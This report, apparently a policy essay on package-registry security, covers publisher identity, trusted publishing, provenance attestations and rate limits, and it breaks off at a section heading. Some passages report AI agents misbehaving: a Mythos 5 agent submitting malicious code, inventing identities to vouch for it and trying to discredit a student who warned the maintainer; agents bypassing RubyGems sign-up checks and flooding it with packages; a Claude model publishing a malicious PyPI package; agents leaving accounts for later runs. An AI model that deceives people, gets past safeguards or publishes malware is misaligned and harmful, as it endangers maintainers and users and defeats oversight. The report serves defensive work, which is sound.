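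Another weakness is that a record of who opened an account may not show who is using it now. An operator can give an agent their own token, and the registry's records will show only the operator. That is tolerable because someone still answers for the uploads. Abandoned accounts are worse. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately left open. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and how later agents found and used them.

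### Credentials signed by the agent's developer

The company that provides an agent could vouch for it cryptographically. The process would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. When a customer starts an agent, the developer issues it a short-lived credential containing a customer reference, and signs it with the matching private key.
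3. The agent presents the credential when it signs up or uploads a package.
4. The registry checks the signature and stores the reference.
5. If something goes wrong, staff send the reference to the developer, which looks up the customer and can stop the agent.

This option protects privacy better than it first appears to, because the registry never has to learn the customer's name. It also gives registry staff a contact who can switch the agent off within minutes, if the developer keeps someone on duty.

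In both incidents the developer was also the operator. If each upload had carried a signed reference, RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI on 12 May, four months before outsiders publicly made the connection, and PyPI could have contacted Anthropic while the model was still preparing its next package. But the credential has to come from a system that the agent can't bypass, such as the gateway that carries its traffic out of the company. Anthropic didn't know that its model had a route to the internet, so it probably wouldn't have put a signing gateway on that route.

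Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, on their own machine, where no developer is present to sign a credential. A registry therefore can't treat a missing credential as a sign of bad intent. It would also have to decide whose signatures to accept. Accepting only those of the largest AI companies would put everyone who runs their own agent at a disadvantage, while accepting anyone's would let attackers sign too. Credentials would help good agents identify themselves, and registries should treat those agents better in return, but they can't use credentials to find malicious agents.

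### Verified legal identity

A strict registry could demand a passport or company registration before anyone publishes. This might well have stopped Mythos 5, which couldn't even get a phone number. It might also have stopped the RubyGems flood, although agents that bypassed email confirmation might have found a similar flaw in an identity check.

A determined attacker can buy or forge documents, or pay someone else to pass an identity check. A verified person can still run a careless agent, and a token stolen from them still works. The registry would also have to inspect documents from all over the world and keep at least some record of them, which would be worth stealing. PyPI hosts more than 900,000 packages and does not currently require a name, so checking the people behind all of them would be a large job.

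Registries could reserve this check for a few cases, such as when an organisation wants an official badge or someone is trying to recover a lost account for a widely used package. Requiring it for all publishing would burden every contributor, and the most capable attackers could still get around it.

### Standards for agent identity

Registries have no finished standard to follow for any of this. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an early document that proposes a project and invites comments. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's main question is how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents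 that have access to enterprise systems.

That problem is easier than a registry's because a company can issue an identity to each of its own agents and refuse all others, while a public registry deals with agents from operators it doesn't know. A registry may be able to use the same methods, but it won't have the company's control over who gets an identity.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and he was due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November. One response, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), is from SpruceID, which builds software for verifiable credentials. These are signed digital statements that the holder can show to others. The technology would suit developer-signed agent credentials, though SpruceID has a commercial interest in its adoption.

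The Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for automated programs to sign their web requests. This is the nearest match to what registries need, because the website and the program can belong to different organisations. The OpenSSF's security principles for package repositories, first issued in 2024, cover email verification, second factors and account recovery. They are a good checklist against account theft, but the first version did not cover agents as account holders.

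### Earned trust: event-stream and XZ Utils

A registry or project can grant privileges based on what contributors have done rather than who they are. A newcomer starts with few privileges and gains more through good work. Some projects also require an established contributor to vouch for a newcomer. Nobody has to prove their identity, and an agent can earn trust on the same terms as a person. However, attackers have defeated this approach at least twice, once quickly and once slowly.

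event-stream was a JavaScript library for handling streams of data, with well over a million downloads a week in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the right to publish. That September the new maintainer released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. A later release of flatmap-stream contained encrypted code that became active only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal users' keys. Another developer noticed it in November.

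The stranger became a publisher of a popular package by doing a little useful work for a tired maintainer. npm could see that the new publisher had a thin record, but it did not notify the projects that relied on the package. A notice would have taken little effort and would have gone out before the malicious code did. A new publisher with a thin record is still a useful warning sign. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), on two credential-stealing releases of an official Microsoft package that November, draws attention to a maintainer account created the same day.

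The attack on XZ Utils took far longer. A contributor known as Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021 and then did competent, useful work. In 2022, several little-known accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to bring in someone else. Collin had written on the list about his mental health and lack of time. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes directly, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on affected Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it the next month while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer.

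A record of good work is evidence of skill and helps a maintainer screen out careless contributors, but it is poor evidence of intent because a patient attacker also does good work until the attack. The complaints on the mailing list also show how easily someone can fake community opinion.

In an AISI exercise, an agent running Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, submitted malicious code in a pull request and created fake identities to press for its approval. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, says that the effort lasted 34 hours and that a second account vouched for the code. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned a maintainer that the pull request contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent then tried to discredit him from a separate account. The maintainer rejected the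 code. AISI stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that it is unclear how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

An endorsement is therefore only as reliable as the account that gives it. If any account can vouch, an agent can open two and have one vouch for the other. Newcomers still need a way to be heard, and a project can read strangers' warnings even if it ignores their endorsements. Demir, whom AISI describes as a member of the public, was right about the code, and Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, wasn't an XZ maintainer.

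### What patience costs an agent

Jia Tan's campaign took more than two years of skilled work, which few human attackers can sustain. An agent needs the same number of months but far less human attention. If a useful pull request costs $5 in computing (an assumed figure) and an agent sends two a week, it would send roughly 240 pull requests for $1,200 over the 28 months between Jia Tan's first patch and the backdoored release. Ten such identities would cost $12,000, and one person could supervise them all. The real cost may be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with a salary.

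Requiring an account to be a month old before it can publish would stop some agents. The runs in Anthropic's incidents were over in a day or two, well before a new account could have published under this rule. Anthropic (2026) also found that its models never deviated from trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and an agent on a short task has no reason to come back in a month. But the reuse of accounts in AISI's tests shows how a later run could inherit an account that is already old enough. An attacker can also open accounts now for use next year. A waiting period therefore stops accidents much better than planned attacks, and it also delays every honest newcomer.

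Trusted contributors should therefore get more convenience but no other privileges. Those with a long record can reasonably have higher limits and fewer routine questions. Their releases should still go through the same malware checks as a stranger's, since Jia Tan would have qualified for any exemption based on track record.

### The case for pseudonymous publishing

Some people have good reasons not to publish under their legal names. They may write privacy tools in a country that punishes it, have a stalker, or have an employer who objects to outside work. Others have used the same handle for twenty years, and their colleagues know them only by that handle. A legal-name rule would drive some of these people away, and their packages would lose their maintainers.

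Registry staff usually don't need a publisher's legal name. They need to be able to confirm that the person publishing today is the one who published last year, contact that person, and cut off their access. A pseudonymous account with a working address and a well-protected login can meet all three needs. A name on a profile adds little by itself. "Jia Tan", for example, looked like an ordinary name, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

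The best argument against pseudonymity is that an anonymous operator has little to lose. The person behind the agent MJ Rathbun could watch it cause trouble for a stranger, then close the account and start again. The victim of a malicious package may also want compensation, which requires an identifiable person to sue. That justifies asking more of people who run agents than of people who publish their own work, because an agent can do harm while unsupervised.

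A registry can let people publish under pseudonyms but require every declared agent to have an owner whom staff can reach, with stronger proof of identity if the agent publishes on a large scale. Some operators will avoid the rule by running agents through their own pseudonymous accounts. Doing so puts their reputation and packages at risk, which may deter an established maintainer somewhat but will do very little to deter someone with a new account.

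## Attesting where a release came from

Account rules determine who may publish a package, but they don't stop someone with a stolen token, as in the LiteLLM attack. Registries have two linked measures against this. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential that only a named build workflow can obtain. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file, and anyone who downloads the file can check it. Both measures identify machines instead of people, so they work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

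### The trouble with stored tokens

Before trusted publishing, a project that released from a build workflow had to save a publishing token in the settings of its code host. The token could stay valid for years, and anyone who copied it could publish from any computer. In September 2025, attackers changed the workflows of many GitHub projects to send stored tokens to outside servers, and obtained some PyPI tokens. PyPI (2025) cancelled the affected tokens and reported that the attackers did not appear to have used them on the registry.

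A project that relies on trusted publishing has no stored token for an attacker to copy. GitHub lists npm, PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and crates.io among the registries that support it. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (2026), a proposal from 30 November, would add it to Swift's package manager. In a July review of recent attacks, GitHub (2026) called removing long-lived credentials from build workflows the "number one thing" a project can do to disrupt such attacks.

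### From build to download

Take an invented Python library, exampledates, with its source code on GitHub and its releases on PyPI. A release goes through these steps:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI, once, which repository and which workflow file may publish exampledates.
2. When the maintainer marks version 2.1.0 as ready, GitHub runs the workflow on one of its servers. The workflow builds the release file and asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short signed message that lists the repository, the workflow file, the commit (one exact saved version of the source code) and some other facts about the run.
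3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and workflow with the maintainer's settings. If they match, PyPI returns an upload credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow computes the file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and puts it in a statement. It also creates a temporary pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature.
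5. The workflow sends the public key and another identity token to Sigstore, a free public signing service that can also sign model files. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the repository, workflow and commit. The workflow signs the statement and discards the private key.
6. Sigstore's public log stores a record of the signature. Anyone can search the log, and nobody can change an old entry without others being able to detect it. The entry also shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.
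7. The workflow uploads the file with its attestation. PyPI checks that the two match and publishes both.
8. The user's tool downloads them, recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, certificate and log entry, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones the user expects.

PyPI checks the workflow's identity at step 3, but Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that it can't share the identity token with users because the token is a credential. The signed attestation puts the same facts in a form that is safe to publish. Maintainers also have no signing keys to look after, which Sigstore presents as one of the main attractions.

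PEP 740, a Python standards document, defines how PyPI stores and serves attestations. A project gets them by default if it publishes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's workflow service, using trusted publishing and the standard publishing tool (PyPI, 2024). npm also generates provenance automatically for packages that use trusted publishing (GitHub, 2025).

The last step, checking the attestation, is the least dependable because users often have to request it. In npm, they run a separate command, "npm audit signatures". For Python, *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* recommends a lock file, which records the exact packages a project uses and can include details of their attestations. If those details disappear or change when someone updates the file, a reviewer should find out why before accepting the update.

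### One attestation, field by field

The attestation for exampledates would contain roughly the following. The values are invented and the long ones shortened.

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| File | exampledates-2.1.0.tar.gz | Statement from the workflow |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 3b7e…91c4 | Statement from the workflow; anyone can recompute it |
| Type | PyPI publish attestation, version 1 | Statement from the workflow |
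| Identity issuer | GitHub Actions | Sigstore's certificate |
| Repository | example-org/exampledates, with its permanent ID number | Certificate, copied from GitHub's token |
| Workflow | release.yml, at tag v2.1.0 | Certificate, copied from GitHub's token |
| Commit | a41f…07d2 | Certificate, copied from GitHub's token |
| Trigger | Someone pushed a tag | Certificate, copied from GitHub's token |
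| Machine | A server run by GitHub | Certificate, copied from GitHub's token |
| Signature | A long string | The temporary private key |
| Log entry | Entry number; 3 December 2026, 14:02 UTC | Sigstore's public log |

The workflow writes only the first three fields. GitHub supplies the facts about the repository and the run, so nobody can pass off another project's workflow as release.yml from example-org. On npm, the statement itself also includes the repository, workflow and commit, in a standard format for build provenance.

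### What a valid attestation proves

If every check succeeds, the user knows that a process with the identity of release.yml, running for example-org/exampledates at commit a41f…07d2, signed an attestation for a file with this hash. If only the project's own code ran in that workflow, the file came from that commit.

An attestation lets a reviewer read the source code at the commit it names with some confidence that the code matches the release. An attested build from the public repository would have stopped Jia Tan from hiding the xz backdoor's build instructions in the release archives. Jia Tan could still have put them in the repository, where other people would have had a better chance of seeing them.

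An attestation does not show that the code is safe, that a person has read it, or that the repository belongs to someone trustworthy. The Claude model that published a malicious package on PyPI could have opened a GitHub repository, named it as the package's trusted publisher and obtained a valid attestation. PyPI's staff would then have had a GitHub account and a commit to investigate, but the package would still have stolen the same credentials.

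Attestations also help after an attack. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, responders could audit the attackers' actions because the project used trusted publishing and attestations (Martin-Jones, *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*).

### SLSA's build levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that ran the build. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades build systems. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

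npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, according to SLSA (2026). That is enough to expose an impostor who uploads a package under a familiar-looking name, because the impostor can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. It doesn't guarantee that the real project's build was clean. At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 they trust the build service.

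Projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub if they run their builds through a shared workflow instead of one they wrote themselves. Users must then also trust whoever controls that workflow. This is still an improvement when one careful team maintains the workflow for hundreds of projects, but an attacker who compromised it could affect all of those projects.

### How many projects use it

At the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, and more than 20% of the year's file uploads came through it, according to PyPI (2025). Those projects are only about one in eighteen of the packages on PyPI, but many packages no longer get new releases, so the share of uploads is the better measure. That share has grown even as total uploads rose from 241,000 new files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025 (PyPI, 2025). Fewer uploads will have attestations, because a project can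 use trusted publishing without meeting all the conditions for generating them.

No comparable percentage for npm appears to be public. The registry receives more than 30,000 packages every day. In August, InfoQ (2026) described trusted publishing there as still optional and unevenly adopted. One obstacle for some maintainers was that npm allowed each package only one trusted workflow, so a project that released test versions from a second workflow often had to keep a long-lived token for it. In September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit.

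At these levels of adoption, a registry can't treat a missing attestation as suspicious in itself, because most honest packages lack one. A missing attestation is more suspicious when the package's earlier releases had them.

### Five tests of provenance

Attackers and researchers have tested the mechanism repeatedly since 2025, with mixed results.

| Case | Did the bad releases have valid provenance? | Would checking it have helped? |
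|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Generally not | Yes, for packages that normally had it |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Yes, in the TanStack releases that began it | Not by the usual checks |
| Red Hat packages, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the check included the branch |
| npm repository-name flaw, October 2026 | Yes, in the researchers' demonstration | Very little |
| Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026 | Probably not | Probably, if earlier releases had it |

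### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm ran when someone installed an infected npm package. It searched the machine for credentials and used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. SecurityWeek reported that more than 180 packages were affected.

Because the worm published with stolen tokens and bypassed the projects' release workflows, its releases would normally have had no provenance. A tool that refused unattested updates to previously attested packages would have blocked them. GitHub says that when a package stops using trusted publishing, the open-source community already investigates whether an attacker published it with stolen credentials. A missing attestation is a useful signal only for packages that had attestations before.

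Trusted publishing would also have slowed the worm's spread by leaving fewer tokens for it to find. That benefit depends on maintainers deleting their old tokens after they switch, because a thief can still publish with any token that remains active.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the Red Hat packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Publishing them took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware, a worm, went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

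This time the attackers used the project's own release workflow. Another TanStack workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's permissions, the same mistake that the hackerbot-claw campaign had looked for earlier in the year. The attackers' code altered files in a cache that workflows share to save time. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attackers' code ran inside it and took its identity token.

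The resulting attestations contained the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. SLSA's account points out that npm received packages from both workflow runs even though the runs failed because TanStack's own tests had found a problem. An alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours, though six minutes was too short for anyone to stop the uploads.

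SLSA argues that a build service meeting Level 3 would have prevented the attack. SLSA publishes the specification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is sound for the cache, because Level 3 forbids one build from tampering with a cache that another build uses. Level 3 would not have corrected the careless workflow that let the attackers in, and they might have found another use for their access. In June, GitHub addressed both weaknesses by changing a widely used tool to refuse strangers' code by default in the riskiest situations and by stopping less trusted workflows from altering the shared cache.

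Someone could also have detected the tampering by rebuilding the packages. An independent party takes the source code at the named commit, builds it on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. The TanStack packages would not have matched. The comparison works well only when building the same source always produces an identical file, which isn't true of many projects.

Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers released more than 30 infected packages under Red Hat's name on npm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a compromised maintainer account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which are parallel copies of the source code. npm accepted the packages, which had valid provenance. Red Hat's protections for its main branch didn't help because the attackers never touched that branch.

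In this case, the attestation recorded that the packages came from a temporary branch, so a rule accepting releases only from the main branch or an approved tag would have rejected them. npm lets a maintainer require a named GitHub "environment", which can restrict which branches may publish. This restriction would have helped unless the compromised account also had permission to change it.

In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

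### Recycled repository names on npm

The flaw that became public in October was in npm's own check. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name but not the permanent ID number that GitHub gives every repository. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. Anyone who took that name could then publish the package without stealing any credentials.

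Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads. Their maintainers had set up trusted publishing but had never released anything through it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After the first such release, npm tied the package to the permanent ID. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages, and nobody knows whether anyone used it against a real project.

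*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a release made this way had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository had the same name as the one in the maintainer's settings, so comparing names would not have exposed the attack. Comparing permanent IDs would have exposed it only if the user already knew the right ID, which no earlier release had recorded. Some users might even have been reassured to see an attestation on a package that had never had one.

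npm could have prevented this, because GitHub's identity tokens already contained the permanent ID. GitHub, which owns npm, had even described the danger in April. When GitHub (2026) put permanent IDs into the part of the token that cloud providers rely on, it explained that the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the old owner's resources. Bloom reported the npm flaw in June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes through it, and the first successful release ties the setting to the permanent ID. An attacker could still exploit a name that changes hands within those two days, but that is a far smaller risk than a setting left open for months.

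### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, which has about 41,000 downloads a week. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz, reports that the first version appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and that both were gone by about 21:30. The malicious code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the package, and searched for credentials to Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub Actions, as *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports.

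The malicious code does not appear to have gone through Microsoft's normal release workflow. The project's repository had no tag for the first malicious version, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a ready-to-install file and a source archive, but this release had no source archive. Wiz concluded that someone may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) considers an account compromise likely, noting that the second version appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* said on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained what happened.

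If someone did upload the files directly, the files could not have had a valid attestation from Microsoft's release workflow. If Microsoft's earlier releases had attestations, a tool that required the same of new releases would have rejected the files. If the attacker instead got inside the workflow, as at TanStack, the tool would have accepted them. Until Microsoft publishes its findings, this case only tentatively supports checking provenance.

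Attackers are also adapting to short-lived credentials. When the malware's second version ran inside a build workflow with the necessary permission, it requested new identity tokens and sent them to the attacker. OpenSourceMalware points out that even a token that soon expires is useful to someone who receives it immediately. Trusted publishing gives attackers less time to use a stolen credential, but an automated attack may need only seconds.

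### Recording an agent's part in a release

If an agent had written every line of exampledates, the attestation would look the same. Staff investigating a flood like the one on RubyGems would also want to know which model produced the code, who operated the agent and whether a person approved the release.

If the build workflow added these facts to its statement, it would only be copying what the project supplied. GitHub can vouch for the repository and commit because it ran the workflow, but it usually has no independent knowledge of which model wrote the code. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. Each fact therefore needs a signature from someone in a position to know it.

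| Fact | Who could vouch for it | Where the record could go | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that serves the model | With the code change | Whether anyone edited the code afterward |
| Operator | The agent's developer, or the registry for a registered agent account | With the upload | Whether someone else was using the credential |
| Approving human | The code host for a code change; the registry for a release | With the commit or the release | Whether the approver was a person and read the code |

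The model is the hardest part of a release's origin to record. The company that serves the model sees its output but not the finished release file, so it can't sign for that file's hash. The company could sign for a proposed code change, and the code host could store that signature with the commit, but the signature would no longer match the code if a person then corrected one line. If an open-weight model ran on the operator's own machine, only the operator could vouch for what it did.

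The operator's identity could come from the developer-signed credential that carries a customer reference. The attestation should contain only that reference, because Sigstore's log is public and a person's name could never be removed from it. Staff could still use the reference to find every release from the same operator, even if the agent had used hundreds of accounts.

Existing standards come closest to covering human approval. SLSA version 1.2 includes a Source Track, which records how a change entered a repository, whether it met the project's review rules, and which accounts took part. A registry that requires human approval of releases could sign a similar record. Either record proves only that an account approved. An agent with access to that account, and to the secret behind its second factor, could have given the approval in place of a person.

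Some developers want authors to sign their releases with a personal key. InfoQ reports that GitHub has declined this request for a decade because signing would deter contributors. A key kept away from the build workflow would have helped at TanStack, where the attackers controlled the workflow but would not have had the key. It would help less against an agent that works on the author's computer and can reach the key. Authors can also lose their keys, a problem Sigstore avoids.

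SLSA's provenance format has no standard field for the model, operator or approver. A registry could add separate attestations that refer to the same file or commit, but it would need to define their contents and decide whose signatures to accept. Approvals are a sensible starting point, since registries and code hosts already hold most of that information. Records of the model can wait until providers offer signatures that survive ordinary editing.

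Until then, most disclosures will be unsigned labels, such as "made by AI" in a package description or an "Assisted-by" line in a commit. SLSA's account of the TanStack attack, for example, ends with a note disclosing assistance from Claude. There is no reason to doubt the note, but readers can't verify it or tell which parts the model wrote. Anyone can add a label to shift blame onto a particular company or leave one out to avoid scrutiny. Labels help maintainers sort contributions from honest people, but staff should not use them to decide who was responsible for an attack.

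### Keeping agents away from the publishing identity

With trusted publishing, an agent that can edit release.yml or push the tag that starts the workflow can cause a release without holding a token. Some projects run agents inside their workflows, for example to write release notes. If the agent runs in the same job as the publishing step, it can request the identity token itself, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent.

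A project can prevent this by running the publishing step in its own job, with no agent in it, and allowing only that job to request identity tokens. It should also limit which branches can publish and require a person to approve changes to the workflow file. PyPI (2025) recommends scanning workflows automatically for mistakes, which would help catch unsafe edits by agents as well as people.

Registries can enforce some of these limits themselves. npm now rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, and from one risky kind of workflow triggered by pull requests. A stranger, or a stranger's agent, can start either one. Registries could also warn users when a package's attestations disappear or its releases start to come from a different branch, and quarantine a release if its publishing run didn't eventually succeed.

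These checks have to be automatic, because agents install packages as well as publish them. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from a few dozen organisations and may not hold elsewhere, but even a tenth of that is more than most people would inspect by hand. A package manager could record which repository and workflow each package came from and block an update when either changes, until the user approves the change.

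## Limiting how much an account can publish

Registries control publishing volume with rate limits, which cap how fast someone can send requests, and quotas, which cap how much someone can publish or store. These limits are useful even when packages have attestations, because two thousand junk packages could all have valid ones. Software can enforce both kinds of limit without staff having to judge what a package is for. However, a publisher who reaches a limit may be able to continue under another account.

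### What to count, and against whom

A registry can limit sign-ups, new package names, new versions of existing packages and the size of uploads. A cap on new names is the most effective of these against spam. But Socket found that the scripts on RubyGems also raised version numbers and published again, so an agent that only wanted storage could have continued under a single name. Size limits mainly save the registry storage space. PyPI allows each project 10 GB by default, which is far more than an agent would need to store a few council web pages.

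The registry also has to decide whether to count uploads by network address, account or organisation. Counting by network address works even before someone has an account, but a whole university may share one address, and an attacker can rent thousands. Counting by account is easy, but on most registries so is opening more accounts. Counting by organisation stops a company from multiplying its allowance by adding staff accounts, unless it can register another organisation.

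A limit on each agent operator would have worked best against the RubyGems flood. A cap of 50 new names a week, shared by all of OpenAI's agents, would have blocked more than 97% of the 2,000 packages, however many accounts the agents had opened. To apply this cap, RubyGems would have needed to know in May that the accounts belonged to one operator, for example from a credential signed by the agents' developer.

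### The limits registries publish

RubyGems' guide lists limits of 100 sign-up requests per 10 minutes and 400 uploads an hour, both per network address. According to the guide, the sign-up and login limits are meant to stop people from guessing passwords and codes and to protect a paid email service. Those purposes have little to do with mass publishing, which may explain why the limits are so generous. The limit on withdrawing gems is stricter, at 10 every 10 minutes. It slows a thief who wants to pull popular gems, but an honest operator who discovered 2,000 packages from a runaway agent would need more than 33 hours to withdraw them from one address.

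crates.io, the Rust registry, had its own flood in 2018. Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) describes an account that started uploading four minutes after it signed up, at roughly one package every two seconds. Within another four minutes the registry had slowed badly. Someone emailed the moderators 28 minutes after the first upload, by which time that rate would have produced about 840 packages. *I may have messed up with crates.io*, an old forum thread, quotes a setting that lets one address publish 30 packages at once and then one a minute. Under that setting, the account could have published only 58 in the same time.

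crates.io also limits new names separately. A refusal message from 2024, which Code Maven reproduces, gives the time when the publisher can try again and an email address for requesting a higher limit. Rust's *Publishing on crates.io* sets no limit on how many versions a package can have in total.

PyPI limits how many new projects an account can create in a given period. npm does not appear to publish a figure for uploads. In an old notice, *api rate limiting rolling out*, npm promises only that logged-in users can make requests faster than anonymous ones. Maven Central announced publishing limits in June 2026. *Open Publishing, Commercial Scale* (Fox, 2026) gives a reason for limits besides spam: commercial platforms and automated systems now use free public registries as production infrastructure.

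These limits also affect honest publishers, especially those who split one project into many packages. In *When crates.io gives 429, cargo should back off and retry later*, a team with 46 packages complains that it reached the limit of 30 partway through a release. The publishing tool stopped, and the person on duty had to finish by hand. In *Request*, a post on Python's forum, the user pace asked PyPI for an exception because 19 packages in a planned release were still unpublished. A limit does less harm if the publishing tool waits and resumes automatically, and if a project can request a higher limit before release day.

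PyPI measured what honest projects do before choosing one of its newer limits. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, so someone with stolen credentials can't add a malicious file to a version that people already trust. The main objection was that projects sometimes add files later to support a new version of Python. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 after the 14 days. Registries could set quotas on new names the same way, by checking how many past newcomers would have exceeded each possible quota.

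### What RubyGems changed after May

During the flood, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team found a flaw in how the registry handled accounts. According to *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, he prepared fixes for it and a related flaw, but before they went live, the agents had used the first flaw to open thousands of accounts and create publishing keys for them. The ordinary sign-up limit may not have applied to these accounts.

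Staff also promised a tighter limit on account creation. The notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in RubyGems* (2026) don't give the new figure, and RubyGems' guide still listed 100 requests per 10 minutes in late August. Outsiders can't tell whether that figure is the one in force. The guide may be out of date, or the stricter rule may be in the new firewall and kept private because publishing it would help attackers.

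If RubyGems allows 100 sign-up requests every 10 minutes from one address, the limit is far too high, because it permits 14,400 a day. RubyGems had about 230,000 users in mid-2025 (Ruby Central, 2025). If they had joined at a steady rate since the site opened in 2009, that would be about 40 new users a day worldwide. A limit of 50 sign-ups a day per address would be 288 times stricter and would still let a class of beginners sign up together.

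The upload limit is similarly loose, since it allows a single address 400 uploads an hour, or 9,600 a day. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) mentions 29,100 gems published between 5 October and 4 November. If that is everything RubyGems received, the whole registry takes in about 940 uploads a day, roughly a tenth of what one address is allowed to send.

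The agents may never have come close to the upload limit. The package list from Kitts and colleagues includes a series named "chatoaifetch" followed by a long number, which appears to begin with the time of creation. If it does, six of these packages appeared in a little over three minutes on 12 May, less than a third of the permitted rate.

### Accounts multiplied by the quota

A group of accounts can publish at most the number of accounts multiplied by the quota for each. Suppose RubyGems had allowed three new names a week to any account less than 30 days old. The agents would have needed 667 accounts to publish 2,000 packages in two days. At 100 sign-ups per 10 minutes, they could have opened these from one address in about 70 minutes, so the quota by itself would have delayed the flood by roughly an hour.

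A stricter sign-up limit changes the result completely. The table assumes that each account has a quota of three names and that the agents can't bypass the sign-up page.

| Sign-ups allowed per address | Accounts from one address in two days | New names they could publish | Addresses needed for 2,000 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per 10 minutes | 28,800 | 86,400 | 1 |
| 50 a day | 100 | 300 | 7 |
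| 5 a day | 10 | 30 | 67 |

Even 67 addresses are not hard to rent, so the strictest limit in the table would stop a stray agent more reliably than a criminal. In May, the agents bypassed part of the sign-up process, so the flaw that let them do this mattered more than any of these numbers.

A quota does little against someone who registers many accounts in advance, as the spam campaign on PyPI that led to the inbox.ru ban shows. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports 254 accounts and 1,525 projects, or about six projects per account. With a quota of three new names a week, each account could have published three on the first day and three more a week later, so the campaign would have reached almost the same total in eight days, rather than the sixteen it actually took. The projects contained no code, and staff learned of them only when a user reported that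 an AI model had recommended installing a project that didn't exist.

A registry can also cap new accounts as a group, so that an agent can't multiply its limit by opening more of them. RubyGems, for example, could publish the first 100 new names a day from accounts under 30 days old and put the rest in a queue for staff. The flood would then have put at most 200 packages on the registry in two days. But honest newcomers would have had to wait behind the other 1,800, and anyone who wanted to delay them could fill the queue on purpose, so staff would need a quick way to pick out the genuine packages.

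### Making accounts costly

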